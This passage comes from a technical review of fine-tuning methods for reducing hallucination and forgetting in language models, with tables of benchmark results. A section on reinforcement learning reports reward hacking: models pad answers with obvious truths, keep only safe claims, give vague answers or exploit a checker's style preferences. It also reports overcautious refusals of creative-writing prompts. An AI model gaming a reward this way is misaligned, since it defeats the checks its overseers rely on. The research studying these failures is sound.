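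*L*task is the ordinary next-token loss, and the mean is over the tokens in the training batch. The student is the model being trained, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The temperature *τ* changes how strongly both sets of predictions favour the most likely tokens. The experimenters used *λ* = 1 and *τ* = 0.5. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%.

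This penalty involves a tradeoff, as does the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. A larger *λ* reduced forgetting but made the model learn new facts more slowly. The worst teacher was a copy saved before any fine-tuning, probably because it had not yet learned the question format and held the student back from learning it.

Methods that restrict the weights instead of the predictions helped much less. The best LoRA run kept 83.4% of held-out facts. Elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that seem important for old tasks, kept 82.6%. Making it much stronger raised this to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

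The penalty seems to work by preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers. In a test with invented place names, applying it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position reduced forgetting from about 10 points to 3, which was as effective as applying the full penalty. Applying it to 76 random tokens did not help.

### New facts or general skills

Training only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, kept held-out accuracy at 93.1%. The model still learned the task, since it answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly, but it learned almost none of the new facts. Training smaller parts of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, gave intermediate results. When one part was trained, the model learned 8.6% of the new facts and kept 91.8% of the held-out ones. When another was trained, it learned 24.2% and kept 88.3%.

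Preventing forgetting in this way therefore kept the model from learning new facts, but it could still learn the skill it was being trained in. A developer who only wants a model to answer in a different style would lose little, but one who wants to teach it about new medicines would lose the main benefit of the training. Self-distillation also avoided most of this loss. In the larger 7B and 8B models, training all of the attention weights still caused forgetting, so the experimenters had to train only one type of attention weight.

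*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* tests whether this holds for ordinary instruction data by comparing the methods on the 15,000 general instructions mentioned earlier, which come from the Alpaca dataset. The AlpacaEval scores are from the fourth of five epochs, so the table gives factual accuracy for both the fourth and fifth epochs.

| Training on Alpaca | AlpacaEval | Held-out facts, epoch 4 | Held-out facts, epoch 5 |
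|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.8% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 80.3% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 84.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 84.7% | 86.0% |

Self-distillation preserved more facts with no visible loss of chat quality. Attention-only training scored 3.3 points below ordinary SFT on AlpacaEval, but this gap is only about seven of the 200 prompts, and the original model's score varied by two points when the experimenters repeated the test.

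After three epochs, ordinary SFT had a held-out accuracy of 86.9%, which was above its final score and higher than either alternative reached at any point. Stopping then would have avoided the loss. The Alpaca experiment did not test mathematics or code, so we don't know from it whether self-distillation affects those skills.

### Interference between similar names

When new facts displace old ones, the model might have run out of storage or picked up a habit of guessing, or the new facts might interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

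To compare these explanations, the experimenters taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of invented places. Some names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), combined parts of real ones. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered held-out accuracy by 39 points and the identifiers by no more than 4. A shortage of storage or a habit of guessing should have caused similar damage with both kinds of name.

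They also made names of intermediate similarity by replacing parts of the realistic ones with random characters. The table shows the results with 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the cosine between the model's representations of the invented names and of real cities, measured before fine-tuning. A value of 1 would mean that the representations point in the same direction.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
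|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory explains the order. Suppose the network stores each fact by linking a vector *k* for the subject to a vector *u* for the answer. A training step on a new subject *j* with answer *a* then changes the score of any answer *y* for an old subject *h* by

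*η* × [*u*ᵧ · (*u*ₐ − *ū*)] × [*k*ⱼ · *k*ₕ]

where *η* is the learning rate and *ū* is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the model represents the two names similarly. After enough such steps, "Greece" can overtake "Italy", and the model gives the wrong country for Milan.

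This account predicts which names will cause more forgetting, but not how much. In the table, similarity rises 1.6-fold, while forgetting rises fivefold. The experiment also covered only one kind of question, so a habit of guessing may still have contributed to the errors Gekhman and colleagues found on unrelated questions.

The model's internal representations of old place names changed more when the new names were realistic. *Don't Make It Up* links a similar shift in activations during fine-tuning to a loss of the ability to express uncertainty.

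### Lost facts and inaccessible facts

A model that no longer gives a correct answer may still store the fact. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on two groups of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new people whose facts resembled only those in B. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined. The model never saw group A again, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse.

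They reproduced this in a simplified network, where each subject's vector combines a part shared by all subjects with a part of its own:

*k*ᵢ = √*α* *μ* + √(1 − *α*) *e*ᵢ

The vector *μ* is the shared part, *e*ᵢ is the individual part, and *α* sets how much the subjects have in common. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the first training steps push every subject in the same direction through *μ*. This makes the new answers more probable for the old subjects too, but it hardly changes the differences between those subjects.

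The network also has a normalisation layer, which keeps the total size of its activations fixed, so a large common shift shrinks the individual parts. Once the network has learned the new facts, it needs those parts to distinguish the new people, and further training reverses the shift. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts build up and cause the slow decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift in the transformer, the collapse disappeared.

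A wrong answer may also be due to format rather than a forgotten fact. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, using answers that gave the correct option and an explanation. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the share of answers that exactly matched a reference answer fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. But accuracy barely changed when they tested a set of the same facts as multiple-choice questions.

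Of 300 questions that the model had answered correctly only before fine-tuning, 77.3% now received an answer that was too long or in the wrong format. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300, so most of the apparent forgetting was reversible, though choosing an answer from a list is easier than recalling it. Format is a less likely explanation for the 15-point loss in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, because its held-out questions had the same format as its training questions.

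Chen, Wang and colleagues also tried a form of self-distillation, using a penalty to keep the model's predictions on Wikipedia text close to the original model's. This raised the TriviaQA score from 44.0% to 51.6%, recovering about a third of the loss, and slightly improved the medical score. For Qwen2.5-7B, the TriviaQA score rose only from 23.3% to 23.7%, compared with 33.0% before fine-tuning.

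### PRISM and the weight of its penalty

Self-distillation treats every training answer alike. PRISM, the method of Xu and colleagues, instead targets claims that seem poorly supported. Before training, a program identifies the factual claims in each answer and gives each sentence a risk score from 0 to 1. A sentence that depends on an earlier, riskier one takes on the higher score. The training loss is

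*L* = *L*SFT + *λ* × mean[−*r* log(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the training answer and *r* is the risk. The mean is over tokens in factual claims. Ordinary SFT pushes *p* towards 1, and the second term pushes it down. If both terms had the same number of tokens, a penalised token would settle at *p* = 1 / (1 + *λr*). With a risk of 0.3, that is 97% for *λ* = 0.1 and 77% for *λ* = 1.

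The penalty applies only if the training token is the model's top choice and would remain so after its probability was multiplied by 1 − *r*, with the probability removed shared among the other tokens. For example, if the token has a probability of 90% and its nearest rival 5%, a risk *r* of 0.3 would change these to 63% and 18.5%, so the penalty applies. A risk of 0.7 would change them to 27% and 36.5%, so it does not. A claim with the maximum risk of 1 therefore never receives the penalty, although it most needs correcting.

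Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with five values of *λ*. The factual average covers one test of whether a supplied text supports the answers and two question sets with retrieved passages. The general average covers MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval. The last column is the general average without IFEval, recalculated from the published scores.

| *λ* | Factual average | General average | IFEval | General average without IFEval |
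|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain fine-tune) | 74.01 | 75.35 | 60.81 | 80.20 |
| 0.01 | 73.65 | 74.23 | 53.42 | 81.16 |
| 0.1 | 74.49 | 77.06 | 63.40 | 81.61 |
| 0.5 | 73.81 | 73.33 | 51.76 | 80.52 |
| 1.0 | 74.10 | 73.85 | 54.53 | 80.29 |

The paper describes a trade-off in which a larger *λ* tends to improve factual accuracy but reduce general ability. The results do not support this well. The factual average rises and falls within a 0.84-point range as *λ* increases, and the run with *λ* = 0.1 has the best score on both measures. Across the five runs, the two averages tend to rise and fall together (a correlation of about +0.8), which is the opposite of a trade-off, although five runs are too few to establish either pattern.

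Most of the variation in the general average comes from IFEval. Its score falls by 7.4 points at *λ* = 0.01, rises above the plain fine-tune's at 0.1, and falls by 9.1 points at 0.5. It seems unlikely that a tiny penalty would do so much damage when one ten times larger does none, so differences between training runs may explain much of this. Without IFEval, every run with the penalty has a higher general average than the plain fine-tune. The best evidence that the penalty harms general performance is the drop in MMLU from 76.19 to 73.12 at the highest weight, but the factual average at that weight is only 0.09 points above the plain fine-tune's.

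With *λ* = 0.1, PRISM scored higher than plain fine-tuning on both averages for all three models that Xu and colleagues tried. However, the improvement for Qwen3-8B is inflated because one plain fine-tune had an unusually low IFEval score.

### Training on what the model can recall

Another approach is to remove unfamiliar facts from the training answers. *Stick to What You Know* uses a method called Recall Rewrite, which splits each answer into claims and has a second language model write five questions about each claim. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions produce a supporting answer and at most two produce a contradicting one. The second model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

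The experimenters applied this to 3,468 conversations and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the result. They compared this method with ordinary SFT and with UNITcut, an older filter that removes claims to which the base model assigns low probability. They asked each model for 500 biographies and 500 descriptions of varied subjects. The table shows the number of claims in these answers. The counts of unsupported claims are calculated from the published percentages.

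| Training answers | Biographies: supported / unsupported | Biographies refused | Varied subjects: supported / unsupported | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,061 / 9,000 | 4 | 8,059 / 2,460 | 69.8 |
| UNITcut | 5,043 / 6,140 | 3 | 8,111 / 1,880 | 68.5 |
| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 / 2,000 | 252 | 6,157 / 1,160 | 68.9 |

In the biographies, Recall Rewrite removed 78% of the unsupported claims but also about half of the supported ones, mainly by refusing half of the requests. UNITcut removed only 32% of the unsupported claims but kept almost all of the supported ones. Reducing hallucination therefore does not have to make answers less informative, though the largest reduction here did.

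The FActScore for biographies rose from 34.1 to 76.4 with Recall Rewrite, but this version of the score counts a refusal as fully supported. Among the biographies the models wrote, the average rose from about 34 to 52.

To check that unknown facts were responsible, the experimenters varied the share of known claims in the training answers and kept the number of refusals constant. When all the training claims were known, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. The model trained only on known claims refused to write 214 biographies, while the other two refused 13 and 4. Since the number of refusals in training was the same, the content of the other answers must have affected how readily the model refused.

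The losses on general benchmarks were small and had different causes. Recall Rewrite scored 3.2 points lower than ordinary SFT on IFEval, which tests instruction following, because the model was overly cautious and refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. On the remaining prompts, the two models scored almost the same (56.3 and 56.5). On GSM8K, a math benchmark, the score fell by 2.3 points because the model made ordinary reasoning errors. It didn't refuse any of those problems.

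### Adjusting the learning rate

The training data can also stay as it is if the model takes smaller steps when it meets unfamiliar material. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, call their version of this FINCH. It sets the learning rate to

*η* = *κ* / √*L*

where *L* is a running average of the training loss and *κ* is a constant. When the loss is 4, the learning rate is half as large as when the loss is 1. In practice there is also an upper limit, which stops the rate from growing too large as the loss approaches zero.

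The formula comes from a bound on how much one training step can increase the loss on old tasks:

forgetting per step ≤ *C*₁*η*√*L* + *C*₂*η*²*L*

The size of a step is the learning rate *η* times the length of the gradient, and Prashant and colleagues prove that this length is at most proportional to √*L*, where *L* is the loss. Setting *η* to *κ*/√*L*, with *κ* constant, therefore keeps the bound on step size constant throughout training. The bound is only an upper limit, so a step with a high loss need not cause any forgetting. The proof is for plain gradient descent, but the experiments use AdamW, a more complex optimiser.

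In one experiment, the researchers taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. The table shows its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these authors and how many points its general scores changed from the original model's. The last column also includes two tests of commonsense reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy on new facts | MMLU | IFEval | Mean of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
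| None | 53.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −19.6 | −9.4 | −9.6 |
| Ordinary SFT, small learning rate | 65.8% | −3.2 | +3.1 | −1.5 |
| Ignoring tokens that are hard to predict | 53.8% | +0.9 | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −9.2 | −9.1 | −7.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

Ordinary SFT on new facts damaged general skills here as well as old facts. Ignoring hard tokens prevented the damage, but the model then learned almost nothing about the authors, much like the model with only its attention layers trained. With FINCH, the model learned as much as it did with ordinary SFT, and there was almost no loss on the general benchmarks. On Llama-3-8B, FINCH also matched ordinary SFT on the new facts and reduced the mean loss from 9.0 points to 1.2, although one commonsense score still dropped by 4.2.

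Ordinary SFT also did worse than FINCH on tests of truthfulness. It lowered Qwen3-4B's TruthfulQA score by 13.9 points, while FINCH lowered it by 2.6. On HaluEval, where the model picks the hallucinated answer from a pair, the score fell by 9.8 points with ordinary SFT and rose by 3.3 with FINCH. In both tests, the model chooses between answers that someone else wrote, so Prashant and colleagues did not measure how often it states falsehoods in answers it writes itself.

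## Preference training and reinforcement learning for factuality

Preference training and reinforcement learning can use a fact-checker to compare the model's own answers and make the more accurate ones more likely. This can reduce hallucination far more than supervised training does. But the model learns whatever raises the checker's score, which can include changes that don't make it more accurate.

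### How a fact-checker's score enters training

For DPO, the model usually writes several answers to each question before training starts. A program scores their accuracy and pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. The pairs stay the same throughout training, even as the model changes.

In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers during training. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. Each answer gets an "advantage":

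advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question, and two earn a reward of 1 while six earn 0. Each of the two good answers has an advantage of +1.73, and each of the other six has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

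### Raising the score without knowing more

Suppose the reward is the share of claims that web documents support, as with VeriScore. An answer with ten claims, six of them supported, scores 60%. The model could raise this score by correcting its errors, but it could also keep only its three safest claims and score 100%, or add ten obvious truths and score 80% without correcting any errors.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

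They designed a reward with three parts to prevent this. If an answer makes *T* claims, of which *F* are supported, then

reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × *J*

The first part rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. In the third, *J* is 1 if a model judge prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. Llama-3.1-8B first learned to reason before answering through SFT, and was then trained with GRPO on about 4,000 factual questions. The table shows averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

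| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, *λ* = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, *λ* = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

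The model with the most accurate answers had the lowest win rate. Its answers contained more correct facts than the original model's, so counting correct claims would not have revealed the problem. The extra facts were often irrelevant. Adding the judge to the accuracy reward raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered accuracy by only 1.6.

Rewarding accuracy alone did not make these answers less detailed, perhaps because of the "+ 1" in the formula. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also favours longer answers. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 1/2 and an answer with twenty scores 20/21.

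A model trained with DPO on pairs chosen for accuracy was about as accurate as the main GRPO model (67.8% of claims supported), but its win rate was only 37.8%. Online training explains only part of this gap, since the GRPO run that rewarded accuracy alone reached 43.5%. Most of the remaining difference came from adding the judge.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues conclude that the training did not reduce helpfulness, but they measured this only on the factual questions, not on mathematics or code. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes another combined reward, which gives points for a correct final answer and for each reasoning step that the evidence supports.

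### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues took a different approach with the all-or-nothing reward described earlier, which they call Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward). It works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 selects real user requests whose recorded replies contain checkable facts.
2. Before training, a program searches Google using each recorded reply and saves up to ten web pages. It drops requests with fewer than three.
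3. During training, the model writes eight answers to each request. For each answer, the program finds the eight most relevant passages in the saved pages.
4. Qwen3-32B compares the whole answer with these passages. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 if it does not.

Binary RAR checks the whole answer at once, which is two to four times as fast as checking each claim with VeriScore. VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the documents don't mention it, while Binary RAR accepts it. In principle, a model trained with Binary RAR could therefore learn to make false claims too obscure for the saved pages to contradict. But the final tests counted unsupported claims as errors, and the error rate still fell sharply.

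Under this reward, an answer with any detected error scores 0. Adding obvious truths therefore doesn't help, but making fewer claims does, and an answer that only says "I don't know" always passes. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with twenty claims has a 36% chance of containing no errors, and one with five claims has a 77% chance.

The KL penalty is what discourages the model from giving such empty answers. Training maximises the average reward minus *β* times the KL divergence from the original model. If training could find the perfect solution to this problem, each answer's new probability would be proportional to

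original probability × *e*^(reward / *β*)

Two answers that both pass get the same reward, so their relative probabilities don't change. The ideal model is therefore close to the original with its failing answers removed. With a graded reward, even small differences in score matter. At *β* = 0.003, if one answer scores 0.05 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 17 million. The objective therefore strongly favors answers that exploit any flaw in the scoring. Real training stops far short of the ideal, and GRPO rescales the rewards, so the formula shows which answers training favors but not by how much.

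### Results against rival methods

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared Binary RAR with four other ways of training the same models. For SFT, they used the most accurate of eight answers to each request. For DPO, they paired the two answers with the largest accuracy gap, if their lengths differed by less than 10%. The other two methods used reinforcement learning, one with VeriScore as the reward and the other with a model judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on two sets of long answers and ten general benchmarks. Minerva contains quantitative science problems, and MBPP contains short Python tasks.

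| Test | Original | SFT | DPO | Quality judge | VeriScore | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False or unsupported claims (%)** | | | | | | |
| Biographies | 76.2 | 75.3 | 66.9 | 80.4 | 51.7 | 45.8 |
| Varied subjects | 47.6 | 46.5 | 39.8 | 50.3 | 29.5 | 29.2 |
| **General benchmarks** | | | | | | |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 55.7 | 53.0 | 55.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| ArenaHard | 18.7 | 17.4 | 18.3 | 18.0 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
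| IFEval | 87.2 | 86.9 | 84.5 | 82.2 | 88.7 | 85.2 |
| PopQA (must answer) | 20.2 | 20.4 | 18.6 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| GPQA (must answer) | 48.2 | 47.9 | 47.5 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 48.8 |
| BBH | 62.4 | 59.4 | 62.3 | 63.1 | 61.4 | 66.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.8 | 91.6 | 90.8 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 93.4 |
| Minerva | 80.7 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 77.7 | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| HumanEval | 83.5 | 83.8 | 86.7 | 83.8 | 83.4 | 86.1 |
| MBPP | 67.4 | 67.0 | 67.8 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 |
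| Mean of the ten | 61.6 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

Binary RAR and VeriScore reduced hallucination almost equally on varied subjects, but Binary RAR did better on biographies, which it shortened by removing mostly false claims. Most of VeriScore's losses were on the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. It lost an average of only 0.4 points on the other eight benchmarks, but it had trained for about half as many steps as the other reinforcement learning runs.

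Training with the quality judge, whose reward does not specifically target factual accuracy, increased hallucination. It also lowered IFEval by 5.0 points and GSM8K by 4.7, more than either factuality reward did. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, it lowered IFEval by 11.8 points. Reinforcement learning can therefore damage other skills without reducing hallucination, so we can't attribute every loss after factuality training to the gain in accuracy.

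The evidence that Binary RAR does not harm performance on other tasks is weaker for Qwen3-4B. Binary RAR reduced the model's rate of false or unsupported claims from 66.2% to 37.7%, compared with 46.9% for VeriScore. But the model's general average fell from 58.7 to 58.2, about the same as with DPO (58.1), and its BBH score fell by 2.4 points, whereas the larger model's rose by 4.0.

To find out which features of the reward mattered, Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried three variants:

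- Converting VeriScore to pass or fail, with a threshold of 50%, still lowered general performance. An all-or-nothing score is therefore not enough if the model can pass by adding safe claims.
- Rewarding the share of claims that no document contradicts led the model to give true but less relevant answers.
- Having the same checker rate the whole answer from 0 to 10 led the model to exploit the checker's preference for certain styles.

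These results support using an all-or-nothing check of the whole answer rather than a graded reward for accuracy alone. They do not show that every graded reward harms chat quality. The VeriScore run lacked a relevance judge, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found necessary. With that judge, their graded reward raised the win rate above 50%.

### The strength of the KL penalty

Like the noise level in NoiseFiT, the KL coefficient *β* reflects the intensity of training, but a smaller *β* means more intense training because it lets the model change more. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set *β* to 0.001, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers, which lowered both its hallucination rate and its AlpacaEval win rate. At 0.003, the answers stayed informative.

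Yet the main Qwen3-8B run used *β* = 0.001, the value that failed in this test, and its AlpacaEval score fell by only 0.8 points. The Qwen3-4B run used 0.003. The smaller model may need a stronger penalty, but the discussion of the test does not name the model used. Either way, we cannot predict from *β* alone how much a model will change.

Answers would get somewhat shorter even in the ideal case, where the model exploits no flaw in the checker. Suppose the original model gives detailed answers 90% of the time and brief answers 10% of the time, and that 10% of the detailed answers and 90% of the brief ones pass the check. Detailed answers that pass and brief answers that pass then each make up 9% of all the original model's answers. A model that keeps only its passing answers will therefore be brief half of the time instead of a tenth, and its users will get less detail.

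A very strong KL penalty keeps the model from learning much. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests a KL penalty in supervised training with low-rank adapters. Without the penalty, a 14-billion-parameter model forgot so much that it did worse on general tests than a 1.5-billion-parameter model that hadn't had this training. A coefficient of 0.1 almost eliminated forgetting, but also almost eliminated learning. This coefficient can't be compared directly with the ones above, because the rest of the training loss is different. The best results came from combining a KL penalty with replay, which mixes in text similar to the model's earlier training data.

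### Does drift predict forgetting?

A better measure of intensity might be how far training moved the model from its original state. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that this distance predicts how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and reinforcement learning, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. At similar scores on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than SFT, even without an explicit KL penalty.

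The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives some of the time, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pulls the model towards whatever answers the training data contains, which may be far from its own. Across both methods, the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting on other tasks. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

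Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea more closely with a small image network that had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many sets of answers were equally correct. Drift explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about recognising clothes. When they trained the network using SFT on the correct labels closest to its original predictions, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the choice of target answers matters more than the algorithm.

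Later tests found a weaker relation between drift and forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), reinforcement learning again caused less of both than SFT, but their correlation across models, methods and datasets was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation after training on one dataset. After training on another, more drift often went with less forgetting on IFEval. Each of these correlations comes from only six runs, so they are very uncertain.

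*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looks inside the model for a better predictor of forgetting. Qwen2.5-3B learned science questions faster with SFT than with reinforcement learning, but SFT disrupted more of the internal circuits that supported earlier skills. Two models whose outputs have drifted equally far could therefore differ in how much their circuits were damaged.

The Binary RAR experiments also show that reinforcement learning does not always cause smaller losses than other fine-tuning methods. Training used the same algorithm on the model's own answers for all three rewards, but the VeriScore and quality-judge runs had lower general averages than SFT and DPO. The VeriScore model kept most of its knowledge, reasoning and coding ability, and its chat scores fell because it had learned to write vague answers, so "forgetting" may be the wrong description. Shenfeld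 and colleagues studied losses on tasks unrelated to the training, and their rule may not cover a bad habit that the reward itself encourages.

### Preference training and overconfidence

Ordinary preference training can increase hallucination if the people or models choosing between answers favour confident ones. It can also add to the overconfidence described earlier, which *The Alignment Paradox* traces partly to the DPO loss. For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, the loss is

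−log *σ*(*βm*)

*m* = log[*p*(*w*) / *p*(*l*)] − log[*p*₀(*w*) / *p*₀(*l*)]

Here *p* is the current model's probability, *p*₀ is the original model's, and *σ* is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin *m* measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer. The loss keeps falling as *m* grows, so training keeps pushing *m* up, even if the model lacks the knowledge to tell the answers apart.

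The paper's remedy is to cap *βm* at 3.8, or at a lower value when the original model was uncertain. Once a pair reaches its cap, it has no further effect on training. The table compares the two versions over ten epochs with Mistral-7B. A confident error is a wrong answer with an average token probability of at least 95%.

| Epoch | Accuracy, standard DPO | Accuracy, capped DPO | Confident errors, standard | Confident errors, capped |
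|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 1,630 | 1,591 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 47.5% | 1,890 | 1,612 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 47.5% | 2,045 | 1,610 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 2,409 | 1,559 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 2,137 | 1,480 |

After one epoch, the cap made almost no difference. With longer training, it prevented a loss of accuracy and a large rise in confident errors. But it mainly limited the damage from extended training, since the capped model still answered more than half of the questions wrongly. Even its lowest count of confident errors was far above the base model's, which was under 100. The cap also preserved more general knowledge, as MMLU fell from 62.69% to 61.76% with standard DPO but was 62.70% with the capped version.

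### Correcting the preference pairs

Developers can also change which answer in each pair training favours. FLAME (2024), an early method, trained models in several stages with separate rewards for factuality and instruction following. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler method, F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual or hallucinated, and F-DPO swaps the two answers if the preferred one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. For every pair with one factual and one hallucinated answer, F-DPO also subtracts *λ* from *m*, the margin between the two answers in the loss, so that training pushes harder to separate them.

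With *λ* = 100, the value in the main experiments, this push lasts much longer than in ordinary DPO. If *β* is 0.1, for example, the push in ordinary DPO has almost disappeared by *m* = 50, while in F-DPO it is still nearly at full strength and doesn't fall to half until *m* = 100. This is the opposite of capping the margin, and *The Alignment Paradox* links wide margins to confident errors, so it would be worth checking whether the errors that remain after F-DPO are unusually confident.

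Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models on 45,000 pairs, some with answers that a language model had deliberately falsified. GPT-4o-mini then scored the accuracy of the models' answers to held-out prompts on a scale of 0 to 10. The table shows the share of answers that scored below 5, which the paper calls the hallucination rate.

| Model | Original | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
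| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than standard DPO in all seven, but Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more than it did before training. Most of the benefit came from changing the margin. In Qwen3-8B, the hallucination rate with standard DPO was 30.2%. Swapping the pairs alone lowered it to 28.0%, changing the margin alone lowered it to 15.0%, and doing both lowered it to 8.4%.

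Helpfulness scores on the held-out prompts also rose in all seven models. One reason may be that Chaduvula and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the training data, to count vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated, so the trained models could not easily improve by saying less. But GPT-4o-mini also scored the results, so some of the gain may come from the models learning its preferences. Judged helpfulness was the only measure of general performance, so the study doesn't show how F-DPO affects mathematics or code.

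### Do the gains carry over to other hallucination tests?

F-DPO's improvement largely disappeared on AlpacaEval's prompts, where the hallucination rate fell in four models and rose in three. Most models made few errors on these prompts before F-DPO, so they had little room to improve. The largest rise was in Qwen3-8B, from 1.7% to 3.0%, or about ten more of the 805 answers, although this model had improved the most in percentage points on the held-out prompts. Its helpfulness score also fell slightly, from 8.21 to 8.00. On TruthfulQA, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on questions with one correct option from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

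Training that reduces hallucination in long answers does not always reduce it in short ones. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with DPO, the share of false or unsupported claims in its long answers fell from 66.2% to 58.7%, but the share of short-answer questions it got wrong stayed at about 69%. Training with binary RAR on the same kind of long answers reduced both, partly by teaching the model to say "I don't know".

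Models that answer questions about images show a similar split. *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OmniLMM-12B before and after RLAIF-V, a preference training method that uses feedback from other models. Higher scores are better, except in the first row.

| Test | Original | After RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (written answers) | 34.0 | 29.0 |
| HaloQuest (written answers) | 39.9 | 62.4 |
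| AMBER (objects, attributes and relations) | 86.9 | 87.4 |
| CRPE (relations between objects) | 51.7 | 52.2 |
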